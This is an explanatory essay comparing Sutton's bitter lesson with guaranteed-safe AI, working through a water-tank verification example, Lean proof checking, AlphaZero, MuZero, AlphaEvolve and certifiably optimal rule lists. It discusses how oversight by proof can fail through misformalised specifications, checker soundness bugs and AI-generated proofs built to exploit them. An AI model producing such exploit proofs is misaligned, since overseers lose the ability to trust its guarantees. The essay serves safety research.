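# The bitter lesson and human-checkable results, with guaranteed-safe AI as the test case

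## What are the bitter lesson and guaranteed-safe AI?

The bitter lesson is the claim, drawn from the history of artificial intelligence, that in the long run, general methods that use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. The name comes from Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Guaranteed-safe AI, or GS AI, is a family of safety proposals under which people use an AI's outputs only if those outputs come with a quantitative safety guarantee, based on a mathematical description of the part of the world that the AI affects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term.

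### Sutton's argument from history

The essay, dated March 13, 2019, starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Yet researchers tend to work as if their computing power will never grow. With fixed computing power, one of the few ways to improve a program is to add more human knowledge. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that can't.

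Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of possible continuations. This dismayed the many researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In Go, some twenty years later, efforts to avoid search by using knowledge of the game proved irrelevant or harmful once programs searched at scale and learned, by playing against themselves, how good a position was. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models, which infer a likely sequence of words from the statistics of sound, won a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They beat entries that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Early computer vision searched images for edges, cylinders and other features that people had designed.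 Modern neural networks have discarded these and use only convolution (the same small filter passing over the whole image) and a few invariances.

From these cases Sutton extracts a pattern with four steps:

1. Researchers build their knowledge into their systems.
2. In the short term this always helps, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back.
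4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning.

The lesson is bitter because the winning approach defeats the one that people preferred.

Sutton's evidence is a handful of cases he chose, with no count of fields in which things went otherwise. The vision case is also less clear-cut than it looks, since convolution itself builds in human knowledge about images. Still, the second step makes the claim harder to refute than it may seem. Hand-built content, meaning content that people write from their own knowledge of a domain, can perform better for years without contradicting the essay. Sutton also grants that using human knowledge and using computation need not conflict. In practice they tend to, because time spent on one is taken from the other, and because built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

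The essay ends with two general conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first is that search and learning keep improving as computation grows, apparently without limit. This is a claim about performance, which future results can support or weaken.

The other is about what designers should build into an AI system. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. These are part of an outside world whose complexity is endless, so he argues that designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture it. In his view, building in what people have already discovered only makes it harder to see how discovery works.

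Someone can accept the claim about performance and reject the advice about contents. They can think that search and learning will always perform best and also that some parts of the world, such as the motion of rigid bodies, are simple enough to write down once and keep. The advice also assumes that the complexity really is endless, which the four cases support only indirectly. They show that people failed to write down enough, which is weaker than showing that no finite description would have been enough.

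### Guaranteed-safe AI in a water tank

The GS AI paper appeared on May 9, 2024. Its seventeen authors include David Dalrymple (known as "davidad"), Joar Skalse, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the physicist Max Tegmark. Dalrymple and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that have a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence, and with systems used where a failure would be dangerous. They propose to get high-assurance, quantitative guarantees for these systems from three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

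A water tank is about the smallest example with all three. A pump fills the tank, water drains through a hole at the bottom, and a controller sets the pump's voltage. Suppose an AI has written the controller, and we don't want the tank to overflow.

The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the controller acted in a given way. Staroletov, Schulte and colleagues, in *Modeling and Verification using Different Notations for CPSs*, a case study of a tank like this one (CPSs are cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment), use a single equation:

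x′ = −γ√x + βu

Here x is the water level, x′ is the rate at which it changes, and u is the voltage. The term βu is the inflow from the pump, and −γ√x is the outflow through the hole, which is faster when the tank is fuller. The constants γ and β depend on the sizes of the tank and the hole and on the strength of the pump. Given a starting level and a voltage, the equation determines the level at every later moment.

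The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. In the case study, it requires the level to always stay below 0.5 metres in a tank 0.65 metres high. The pump could break this limit, because with the published constants, a pump stuck at full power would raise the level until outflow matched inflow at about 1.2 metres, nearly twice the height of the tank.

The verifier establishes how far the controller meets the specification according to the world model. In the case study, the controller switches the pump off when the level passes 0.49 metres and keeps it off until the level has dropped to 0.45. While the pump is off, u is zero and the equation becomes x′ = −γ√x, which is negative whenever there is water in the tank, so the level falls. Since the level was below 0.5 metres when the pump stopped, it stays below 0.5 while the pump is off. When the pump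 is running, the level is below 0.49. The specification therefore holds at all times.

Staroletov and colleagues used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems mixing continuous motion with sudden switches, to check the part of this argument in which the pump is off. This is the only part where the limit could be breached. KeYmaera confirmed every step. The work also revealed an easily missed assumption that the controller switches off the pump some distance below the limit, here one centimetre. The proof fails if that margin is zero.

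They had also run a 2,000-second simulation of the controller with one sequence of target levels, and the plotted curves looked right. Another sequence might still push the level over the limit, and no number of further runs would exclude every other one, whereas the proof covers them all. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same objection to testing as a basis for trusting advanced AI, where tests leave far more unchecked. A general-purpose system will meet situations that no tester thought of, and a long record of passed tests doesn't by itself bound the chance of a disaster in the next situation. A verifier could in principle supply such a bound. If the pump sometimes failed to switch off, and the world model included how often, the guarantee would be a probability of overflow rather than "never". Dalrymple and colleagues also grade weaker and stronger versions of each component, so not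 every version of GS AI requires a complete proof.

However strong the guarantee is, it holds only according to the world model. For example, Bredereke's (2003) classroom exercise *water level controller* models a second tank, whose valve takes two seconds to respond. The level rises by 1 unit per second while the valve is open and falls by 2 per second while it is closed. The controller signals the valve to close at level 10 and to open at level 5. Because of the delay, the level climbs to 12 before the valve closes and sinks to 1 before it opens, so "never above 12" is provable. If the model left out the delay, "never above 10" would also be provable, by a valid argument, but the real tank would exceed that limit on every cycle.

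### Formal proof and proof checkers

The argument about the pump was in English, so a reader has to judge whether each step follows. A formal proof is an argument in a language so precise that checking it takes no judgement, because every step must apply one of a fixed set of rules. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step does. It doesn't have to find the proof, so it needs no mathematical insight.

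Lean is a programming language and the most popular proof system among mathematicians, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, released it in 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). A small program called the kernel checks the proofs. De Moura demonstrated it with a simple example in a talk titled *Lean* (2026). A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies k = 1, and the kernel confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3. If one supplies k = 2, the kernel rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

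Serious proofs are far longer, but the work is divided in the same way. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, discusses a standard for proof systems based on this division. A proof may run to several megabytes while the program that verifies it stays small, so a doubter can check the proof independently with a trusted checker. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare proofs to the certificates of cryptography, which one party produces and another checks. The kernel performs the same check whether a person, an automated routine or an AI found the proof. Formal proof is attractive for AI safety because a proof is no less valid when it comes from a black box, a system whose outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they can't follow.

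AI systems now find many of these proofs. Taylor credits recent advances in AI with letting mathematicians formally verify their own papers. De Moura describes a general-purpose AI that translated zlib, a data compression library, into Lean, got the translation to pass the test suite, and then proved that decompressing the compressed data always returns the original. The theorem applies to data of less than one gigabyte, at every compression level. It doesn't cover how fast the program runs, because speed isn't part of the theorem's statement.

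A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example in which two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts this misformalised statement as well-formed. The error would be found quickly, because a false statement has no proof. A misformalised statement is more worrying when it is true but describes the wrong thing. If the tank's specification referred to the level sensor's reading instead of the actual water level, it could have a flawless proof, and a stuck sensor would still let the tank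 overflow.

Checkers can also have bugs. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a false statement through. For proofs that may be designed to exploit such bugs, including unreviewed AI-generated ones, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends writing the statement separately in a trusted environment, building the proof where it can do no damage, and running it through independently developed checkers. The result then depends on the soundness of Lean's logic, the tools around the checkers, the absence of a bug that all the checkers share, and the person who wrote the statement. The technical parts are small enough for specialists to examine at length once for everybody, but the statement is new each time.

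### The apparent conflict

Sutton warns against building knowledge of the world into AI systems, but Dalrymple and colleagues want an AI to come with explicit knowledge of the world, written in code, equations or logic that people can examine part by part. Even for the tank's equation, people had to type in the constants of the pump and Torricelli's law, a seventeenth-century discovery about how fast water leaves a hole. A world model for a delivery robot would have to cover space, objects and other agents, and Sutton lists all three among the things to leave out.

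If people have to write such models, the four-step pattern suggests that GS AI would do well on tanks and other early demonstrations, then level off while black-box systems without guarantees kept improving with every new generation of computers. Users would have to give up more and more performance to keep the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this objection in their paper. But they can't avoid it by dropping the world model, because without some description of how water moves, a verifier cannot derive that the tank will not overflow.

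## Does a lesson about how systems are made also cover what they produce?

The bitter lesson counts against GS AI only if people have to write the world model themselves. Written out, the objection has four steps:

1. In the long run, search and learning beat hand-built knowledge.
2. GS AI needs an explicit world model.
3. Explicit models are hand-built.
4. So in the long run, GS AI will lose to systems that have no such model.

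Step 3 is an assumption found in neither the lesson nor the definition of GS AI. Sutton's four cases compare ways of making a system and barely address whether people can read what the system produces.

### Two claims and four kinds of artifact

One claim is about method and performance: computation beats encoded knowledge. The other is about results: what computation produces can be explicit. Anyone who accepts both has to reject step 3. An artifact, meaning anything a process leaves behind that people can use or examine, can fall into any of four groups:

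| | Explicit | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **Made by people** | Rules of thumb for judging a chess position | An old codebase that nobody can follow |
| **Made by computation** | A game strategy found by searching over programs | A trained value network, which estimates who is winning |

Stockfish, a leading chess program, used to judge positions by rules of thumb. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety. A value network does the same job with many learned numbers that have no labels. To find strategies by search, the system in *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) has a language model rewrite whole game-playing programs of 500 to 1,700 lines and keeps the versions that play best.

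The old codebase is a black box in practice if nobody can tell what the program will do without running it, even though every line has a defined meaning. Machine-written code can end up the same way. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines algorithms that language models wrote for packing items into bins. The researchers could read one of these algorithms line by line, but explaining why it worked took scheduling expertise and several rounds of experiments, about as much effort as a black box would have needed.

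*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) shows more generally that as programs get longer, the share of them that have a much shorter description of how they work tends to zero. That share is out of all possible programs, nearly all of them useless, so it is weak evidence about programs that someone has selected for doing a job well. Still, being written in code is clearly not enough to make an artifact checkable by people. It has to be explicit and also short enough for them to check.

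### The gap between the best artifact and the best checkable one

With that condition, the open question can be put precisely. Take a task with a score, and a computation budget C. Let B(C) be the score of the best artifact of any kind that this budget can produce. Let E(C) be the score of the best one that is explicit and short enough for people to check. Then

E(C) ≤ B(C)

because every artifact that competes for E also competes for B. Checkable artifacts can tie with the best but never beat it. What matters is the gap, G(C) = B(C) − E(C): how large it is, and whether it shrinks as C grows.

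The bitter lesson predicts that B will keep rising with C, and that search and learning will produce the winner. It makes no prediction about G, because people can also use search and learning to look for short programs, which raises E.

For some tasks the gap is zero. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Nobody knows how many rules Go would take. Lillicrap and Kording expect a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of rules, the rest would still hold a lot of information about how to play better. E would then rise slowly as the rulebook got longer, and people would run out of patience long before E reached B.

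The length limit also leaves only finitely many texts to search, so at some budget the search will have found the best one, and E stops rising. More computation may well narrow the gap at first, but after that point the gap can't shrink unless people become able to check longer texts. Whether it closes depends on the task, because the best short text performs close to the best possible level on some tasks and not on others.

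A system made by computation need not be opaque, though people often infer that it must be. The Python programs in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) are a counterexample. Language models refined these programs using records of play, and on Atari video games they performed about as well as neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

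A theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) limits how faithfully a short text can summarise a given black box, but it doesn't support the inference, because it leaves open how well a short text can perform. The paper measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Any explanation shorter than this by more than a fixed constant must give a different output from the model on at least one input, since otherwise it would itself be a shorter program for the model. A different output doesn't have to mean a lower score, however. A short chess program could choose a different move from a network and be right.

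*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the valuable part of a language model is identical to the part people can't explain. This may be true of the model itself. But when the model writes a readable program that plays a game well, the program is valuable too, and people can examine it without knowing how the model came up with it.

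The second, opposite bad inference is that explicit results are competitive because they are possible. We can't infer the size of G from the fact that computation can produce explicit artifacts. For example, the learning method in *DiPRL* (2026) produces readable policies (rules for choosing actions) in a small language whose only control structure is "if–else". If the best strategy needs a loop, the method may settle on an "interpretable but suboptimal program".

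There is little evidence on how the gap changes with computation. The most direct attempt to measure something like it comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) added a layer to their networks that routes much of each prediction through concepts with human-readable names, drawn from a library of over 33,000. They trained networks with and without this layer across a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

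This is encouraging evidence that the drawbacks of interpretability need not grow with scale. But the network below the concept layer is as opaque as any other, and part of the prediction still bypasses the named concepts. The model is therefore far from a text that people can check line by line, so it provides little evidence about G itself.

### Rules and play in chess and Go

Chess, one of Sutton's own examples, shows why the gap has to be measured separately for each part of a system. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, was less purely a victory for computation than Sutton suggests in his essay. In notes on the essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second but evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. Nielsen calls it a hybrid and guesses that a purely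 learned system would have lost to it in 1997.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built twenty years later, learned its judgement instead. People still supplied the rules, exactly and in full. A hand-written simulator worked out which moves were legal, what position each move led to, when the game was over and who had won. Everything about playing well came from self-play, in a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an expected result, v.
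2. A tree search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations in the simulator. Its choices give a better set of move probabilities, **π**.
3. The program plays a move according to **π** and continues until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p**, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the expected result towards the real one, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.

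Search improves on the network's first prediction, and the network then learns to predict what the search would have found. In chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess), by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and a version of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40.

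So AlphaZero had explicit, hand-built rules and black-box play. In GS AI terms, the simulator was a world model and the winning condition was a specification, though it described a goal and not a limit on harm. The hand-written rules couldn't hold the program back in the way Sutton's pattern predicts, because the rules of chess are correct and complete by definition, so there was nothing more to learn about how a bishop moves.

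Dalrymple and colleagues use the same example. They write that the rules of chess are less complex than a policy that plays chess well, and that stating the axioms of Euclidean geometry is much easier than writing a program that is good at proving theorems from them. Likewise, a readable world model may be easier to create than a readable policy that performs well. This matters because GS AI lets the policy remain a black box. The gap must be small for the world model and the specification, but it can be any size for the policy. They add that which of the two is easier to make readable is an empirical question in each domain, and chess is an especially favourable example.

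In chess, the gap in playing strength does look large. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network that could judge positions in place of the hand-written features, and for a few years users could run the program with either. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, reports a test of the two (NNUE is the network and HCE the "handcrafted evaluation"). The hand-written version played 14,000 games against other engines and was rated 3484, 295 points below the network version. Under the usual rating formula, a lead of that size means scoring about 85% of the points in a match.

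A reader objected that the developers had by then tuned the rest of the program to suit the network. Another reader replied that the last version built around hand-written features had a rating of 3470, so the tuning had at least not made those features weaker. The developers removed the hand-written features altogether in Stockfish 16.1 (2024), and Stockfish 19 (2026) still relies on a network.

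The 295 points are only the distance between one network and one hand-built formula. They aren't G, because E would be the score of the best checkable formula that computation could find, and nobody seems to have searched for one with nearly as much effort as goes into the networks. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes a small start, in which language models write the features as code and chess positions are one of the test cases. The distance was even greater in Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, whereas the hand-built approach had worked well in chess.

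### When the rules are learned too

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, replaced the simulator used in search with a network that takes an internal state and a proposed move and outputs the next internal state (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). The program must be able to predict good moves, the likely winner and any points scored from the internal state, but the state doesn't have to correspond to a board. MuZero still relied on the real game's hand-written rules to determine which moves were legal in the current position and to supply the results from which it learned.

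MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, so replacing a perfect explicit model with a learned one added little or no strength in these board games. The benefit came on 57 Atari games, where no perfect model was available and MuZero saw only images on a screen. Its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best system, which it beat on 42 of the games. The experiments included no explicit model of the Atari games, so they don't show how a learned model compares with an explicit one there.

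The learned rules are also hard to inspect. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures stayed close to the real game for several moves ahead but were blurry by twenty. In three Atari games they went wrong sooner, with balls and ghosts smearing or disappearing. MuZero still played well because its search made up for the errors, and adding the decoder did little harm to its play. But the pictures show only what the model predicts, not the rule it uses to make those predictions.

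A more serious problem for safety appears in *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then asked each agent's model to predict the rewards from different ways of acting. The predictions got worse as the behaviour moved further from what the agent had done in training. This does limited damage in play because the search favours familiar moves, but a verifier has to find out what would happen if the AI did something unusual. A learned model can therefore be good enough for superhuman play and still be a poor basis for a guarantee.

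### Two readings of Sutton's second conclusion

Chess has exact rules because people invented it, but the rest of the world doesn't. Sutton's second conclusion, which advises against building in knowledge of the world, is the strongest passage against the claim that computation can produce good explicit models. It can be read in two ways.

On the first reading, the lesson is a warning to designers about who should do the work. Sutton writes that the right methods can find good approximations to the world's complexity, but that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". This doesn't restrict the form of the approximations, which could be networks or a few thousand lines of code. Sutton also wants agents that "can discover like we can", and human discovery often ends in something short and explicit, such as Torricelli's law. If this reading is right, a world model that a machine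 writes and people check is consistent with the lesson, and step 3 of the objection is false.

On the second reading, the conclusion is about knowledge itself. If the world's complexity is endless, no text short enough for people to check will capture it, whether a person or a machine writes it. E would then level off while B kept rising, and GS AI would fall behind everywhere except in closed settings like the water tank.

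The first reading fits the wording better, since it would be odd to ask for methods that find good approximations if there were none to find. But the second could be true whatever Sutton meant, and Lillicrap and Kording argue for something close to it. They point out that the code that trains an image-recognition network can be under 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights. Most of the information in the trained network comes from the world, which is full of facts that follow from no principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. Attempts to shrink networks for one standard image-recognition test had stalled at about 100,000 parameters, and even those small networks were unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may still find a compact language to describe what trained networks do.

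Any single fact about balloons is easy to write down, however. The difficulty is that there are so many, and a world model for a particular purpose can leave most of them out. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the model doesn't have to be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the AI. A delivery robot's model has to include the fact that a child may run after a balloon, but it can leave out the song.

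Some parts of the world also seem to have short descriptions that are worth building in. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who reports that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but become solvable once people build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agrees, and suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. But Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out, and AlphaZero did without them when it beat AlphaGo Zero, which used the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. Building in symmetries may also stop helping in physics if enough computation becomes available.

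Nielsen's main complaint is that "temporary" could mean any length of time. Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective could refer to five years or a hundred, so nobody can use it to choose an approach for the next ten. Nielsen also observes that people didn't produce operating systems and pocket calculators by training networks, and concludes that the lesson is a useful heuristic but no substitute for trying things out. These examples show that explicit artifacts can be the best available for some jobs, but not that people have to write them, since an operating system written by a trained model would still be code.

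The second reading is most convincing for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both readable and highly accurate, and accept that there may be a fundamental trade-off between the two. To avoid it, they have the model list a range of things a person might do instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier then has to show that the AI's plan is safe for everything in that range.

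## Has massive computation produced results that people can read or check?

Massive computation has produced results in mathematics and software that people can read or check, but nobody can read many of the results that a machine can check. Results come in three grades. A result is *readable* if people can follow it and see why it works, like the three rules for unbeatable tic-tac-toe. It is *machine-checkable* if a program can confirm that it is correct, whether or not anyone understands it. It is *test-only* if people can learn about it only by trying it out. AlphaZero's network is test-only because people can play against it, but no number of games would prove that it never blunders.

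Explicit artifacts can have any of these grades. For example, the old codebase that nobody can follow is test-only unless somebody proves something about it. A result can also be both readable and machine-checkable. A proof that only a machine has checked can move to a higher grade when somebody finds an explanation for it.

### Evolving programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, looks for programs that solve a mathematical problem well. Its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) uses the same loop:

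1. A person writes an evaluator, which is a program that runs any candidate and gives it a numerical score, and supplies a simple program to start from.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes variations on them.
3. The evaluator runs each variation and scores it.
4. The high scorers join the pool from which the language model gets its next examples.

The language model can be wrong most of the time, because bad variations get low scores and drop out.

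Searching for a program that generates an object can work better than searching for the object directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the puzzle of joining 50 points with as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four edges. A direct search changes one edge at a time and tends to get stuck on a messy arrangement that no single change improves. The best arrangement is very regular, so a short program can generate it, but most of the messy ones have no short program. Searching through short programs therefore avoids many dead ends. On problems like this one, looking for a readable program doesn't lead to a worse result, because the best object is also one of the easiest to describe.

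FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each axis, where no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points; the previous record was 496. Researchers learned more from a different program, which built an object that mathematicians use to construct cap sets in very high dimensions. When Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues read the code, they noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They then restricted the search to objects with that symmetry, and raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with the dimension n from about 2.2180ⁿ to 2.2202ⁿ. Symmetries are on Sutton's list of things to leave out, but FunSearch did better here after people built in a symmetry they had read off its own code.

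Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In most cases it rediscovered the best known solution, and in several it found a better one. One problem was to make a Kakeya set as small as possible. Such a set lies in a cube of p × p × p points, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around at p, as on a clock, and it contains a complete line in every direction. The researchers scored each of AlphaEvolve's programs on many large primes, which favoured methods that work for all of them.

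For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found the following recipe. Let S be the set of numbers that are squares in this arithmetic, including 0, and let g = (p − 1)/4. Take every point of the form

(x, (q₁ + q₂)/2 − x² − g, (q₁ − q₂)/2)

where x is any number and q₁ and q₂ are in S. Then add the points (0, y, z) for which y + z² is in S, and all the points (0, y, 0).

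A reader can estimate the size of this set by hand. S has (p + 1)/2 members, so there are p choices of x and (p + 1)²/4 choices of the pair q₁ and q₂, which makes about p³/4 + p²/2 points. There are about p²/2 extra points with x = 0, but about p²/8 of these were already in the set. The total is roughly p³/4 + 7p²/8. Subtracting 1/8 gives the exact bound, which is 53 of the 125 points for p = 5.

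The result improves only slightly on earlier work, since the two leading terms were already known, but it has both of the better grades. Deep Think, another Google AI, derived the formula for the size and proved it, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves that explained why the leftover term grows like p³ᐟ². That proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

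The mathematicians learned more from a program that did less well. For Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The mathematicians replaced the surfaces with simpler ones, added some randomness, and got a construction that beat both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record. Terence Tao, one of the four authors, wrote a separate paper about it. An artifact with the same score that they could only test would have been of little use to them, because they would have had nothing to simplify.

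Readability depended on what the researchers chose to ask for, though. When they only wanted the best possible object, they had AlphaEvolve write programs that spend a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, searching for one. These programs are hard to interpret, but an evaluator can still measure whatever they find. The evolved code has also grown longer, and so harder to read, from 10 to 20 lines in FunSearch to as many as hundreds in AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues got readable general recipes more easily when they showed AlphaEvolve less data, giving it only its best solutions for small cases.

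### Programs from networks and rules from data

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted programs from inside trained neural networks, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve never examine the inside of the language model. The researchers trained small recurrent networks, which read an input item by item while updating an internal state, on tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their method translated the internal states into whole numbers or bits and tabulated how each state and input led to the next state. It then searched for a short formula that reproduced the table and wrote that formula as a few lines of Python.

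The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, asked to write the programs directly, solved 30 but failed on 13 that the method solved. Language models have since become far better at writing programs, so this comparison is out of date. The work still showed that a learned algorithm can sometimes be recovered as code without any human-written examples of code. But the networks were tiny, and people already knew short programs for many of the tasks.

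Tegmark, one of the researchers on that project, proposes a more ambitious version in his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025). People would use powerful networks to discover algorithms, have AI rewrite what the networks have learned as verified code, and deploy only the code. Tegmark conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He reasons that cats can't write down any of what they know, people can write down a modest part, and a superintelligent AI would manage more. This analogy has only two data points. The skills a system can't express could also grow faster than those it can, and the fraction would then shrink even as the amount of extracted code grew.

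For tables of data, there is a method that finds the best readable rules and proves that they are the best. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe a program called CORELS, which came out of work with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. On records from Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether somebody will be arrested again within two years:

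- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use. CORELS gives every list a penalty equal to its share of wrong predictions plus a small amount for each rule, and builds lists from the top down. Later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones, so if the first two rules alone have a larger penalty than the best complete list so far, the program can discard every list that starts with those two rules. Once the program has checked or discarded every list, the best one it has found provably has the lowest penalty for those records. In the previous section's terms, this is a rare case where we know E, the score of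 the best checkable artifact, exactly for one kind of artifact.

Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often do about as well as black boxes on structured data with meaningful columns. Whoever decided that age and prior offences were worth recording had already done much of the work. Re-arrest is also hard to predict by any method, and COMPAS and the rule list are both wrong for about a third of people. When chance plays such a large part, many different models get similar scores, so it isn't surprising that one of them is short. In an image, a single pixel means almost nothing, so rules about individual pixels are of little use.

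### Why a short program can check a proof of any length

A formal proof can be thought of as a numbered list of statements, each of which is either an axiom, which the checker accepts outright, or the result of applying one of a fixed set of rules to earlier statements. One such rule takes "A" and "if A then B" and yields "B". The checker goes down the list, and for each derived line it applies the rule to the earlier lines that the proof cites and compares the result with what is written. If the axioms are true and no rule leads from truth to falsehood, then every line is true, including the last, which is the theorem.

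The proof checker only has to contain the axioms and the rules, so a longer proof takes longer to check but doesn't require a longer program. Tegmark says such a checker is 300 lines of Python. Lean's logic is more elaborate and its kernel is longer, but the kernel doesn't have to grow with the proof either.

With a proof checker, only the statement has to be short enough for people to check, because the checker verifies the proof, however long it is.

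Massive computation settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. They gave the computer two conditions for every triple, such as 3, 4 and 5: at least one of the three is red, and at least one is blue. It took 800 processor cores about two days to show that no colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 meets all the conditions.

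The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. A typical step adds a condition that follows from the existing ones, and the checker confirms it by assuming the new condition is false and deriving a contradiction. The last step is a contradiction that needs no such assumption. A machine can check the proof, but for practical purposes no person will ever be able to read it. It splits the problem into an immense number of cases and gives no hint of why the colouring fails at 7,825 in particular.

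### Proofs written by AI

AlphaProof uses learned judgement rather than brute elimination of cases. DeepMind trained it with a loop like AlphaZero's, but here a move is a step in a proof and a win is a proof that Lean accepts. Together with a system for geometry, it performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. According to Lean's published timeline, DeepMind announced in May 2026 that a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, had proved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

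Later that year, on October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts of AI proofs, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Retraction Watch also reported that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

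The three withdrawn papers had not been formally checked. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, but Xena reports that these three did not. Six weeks later, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted so far, while several without one had.

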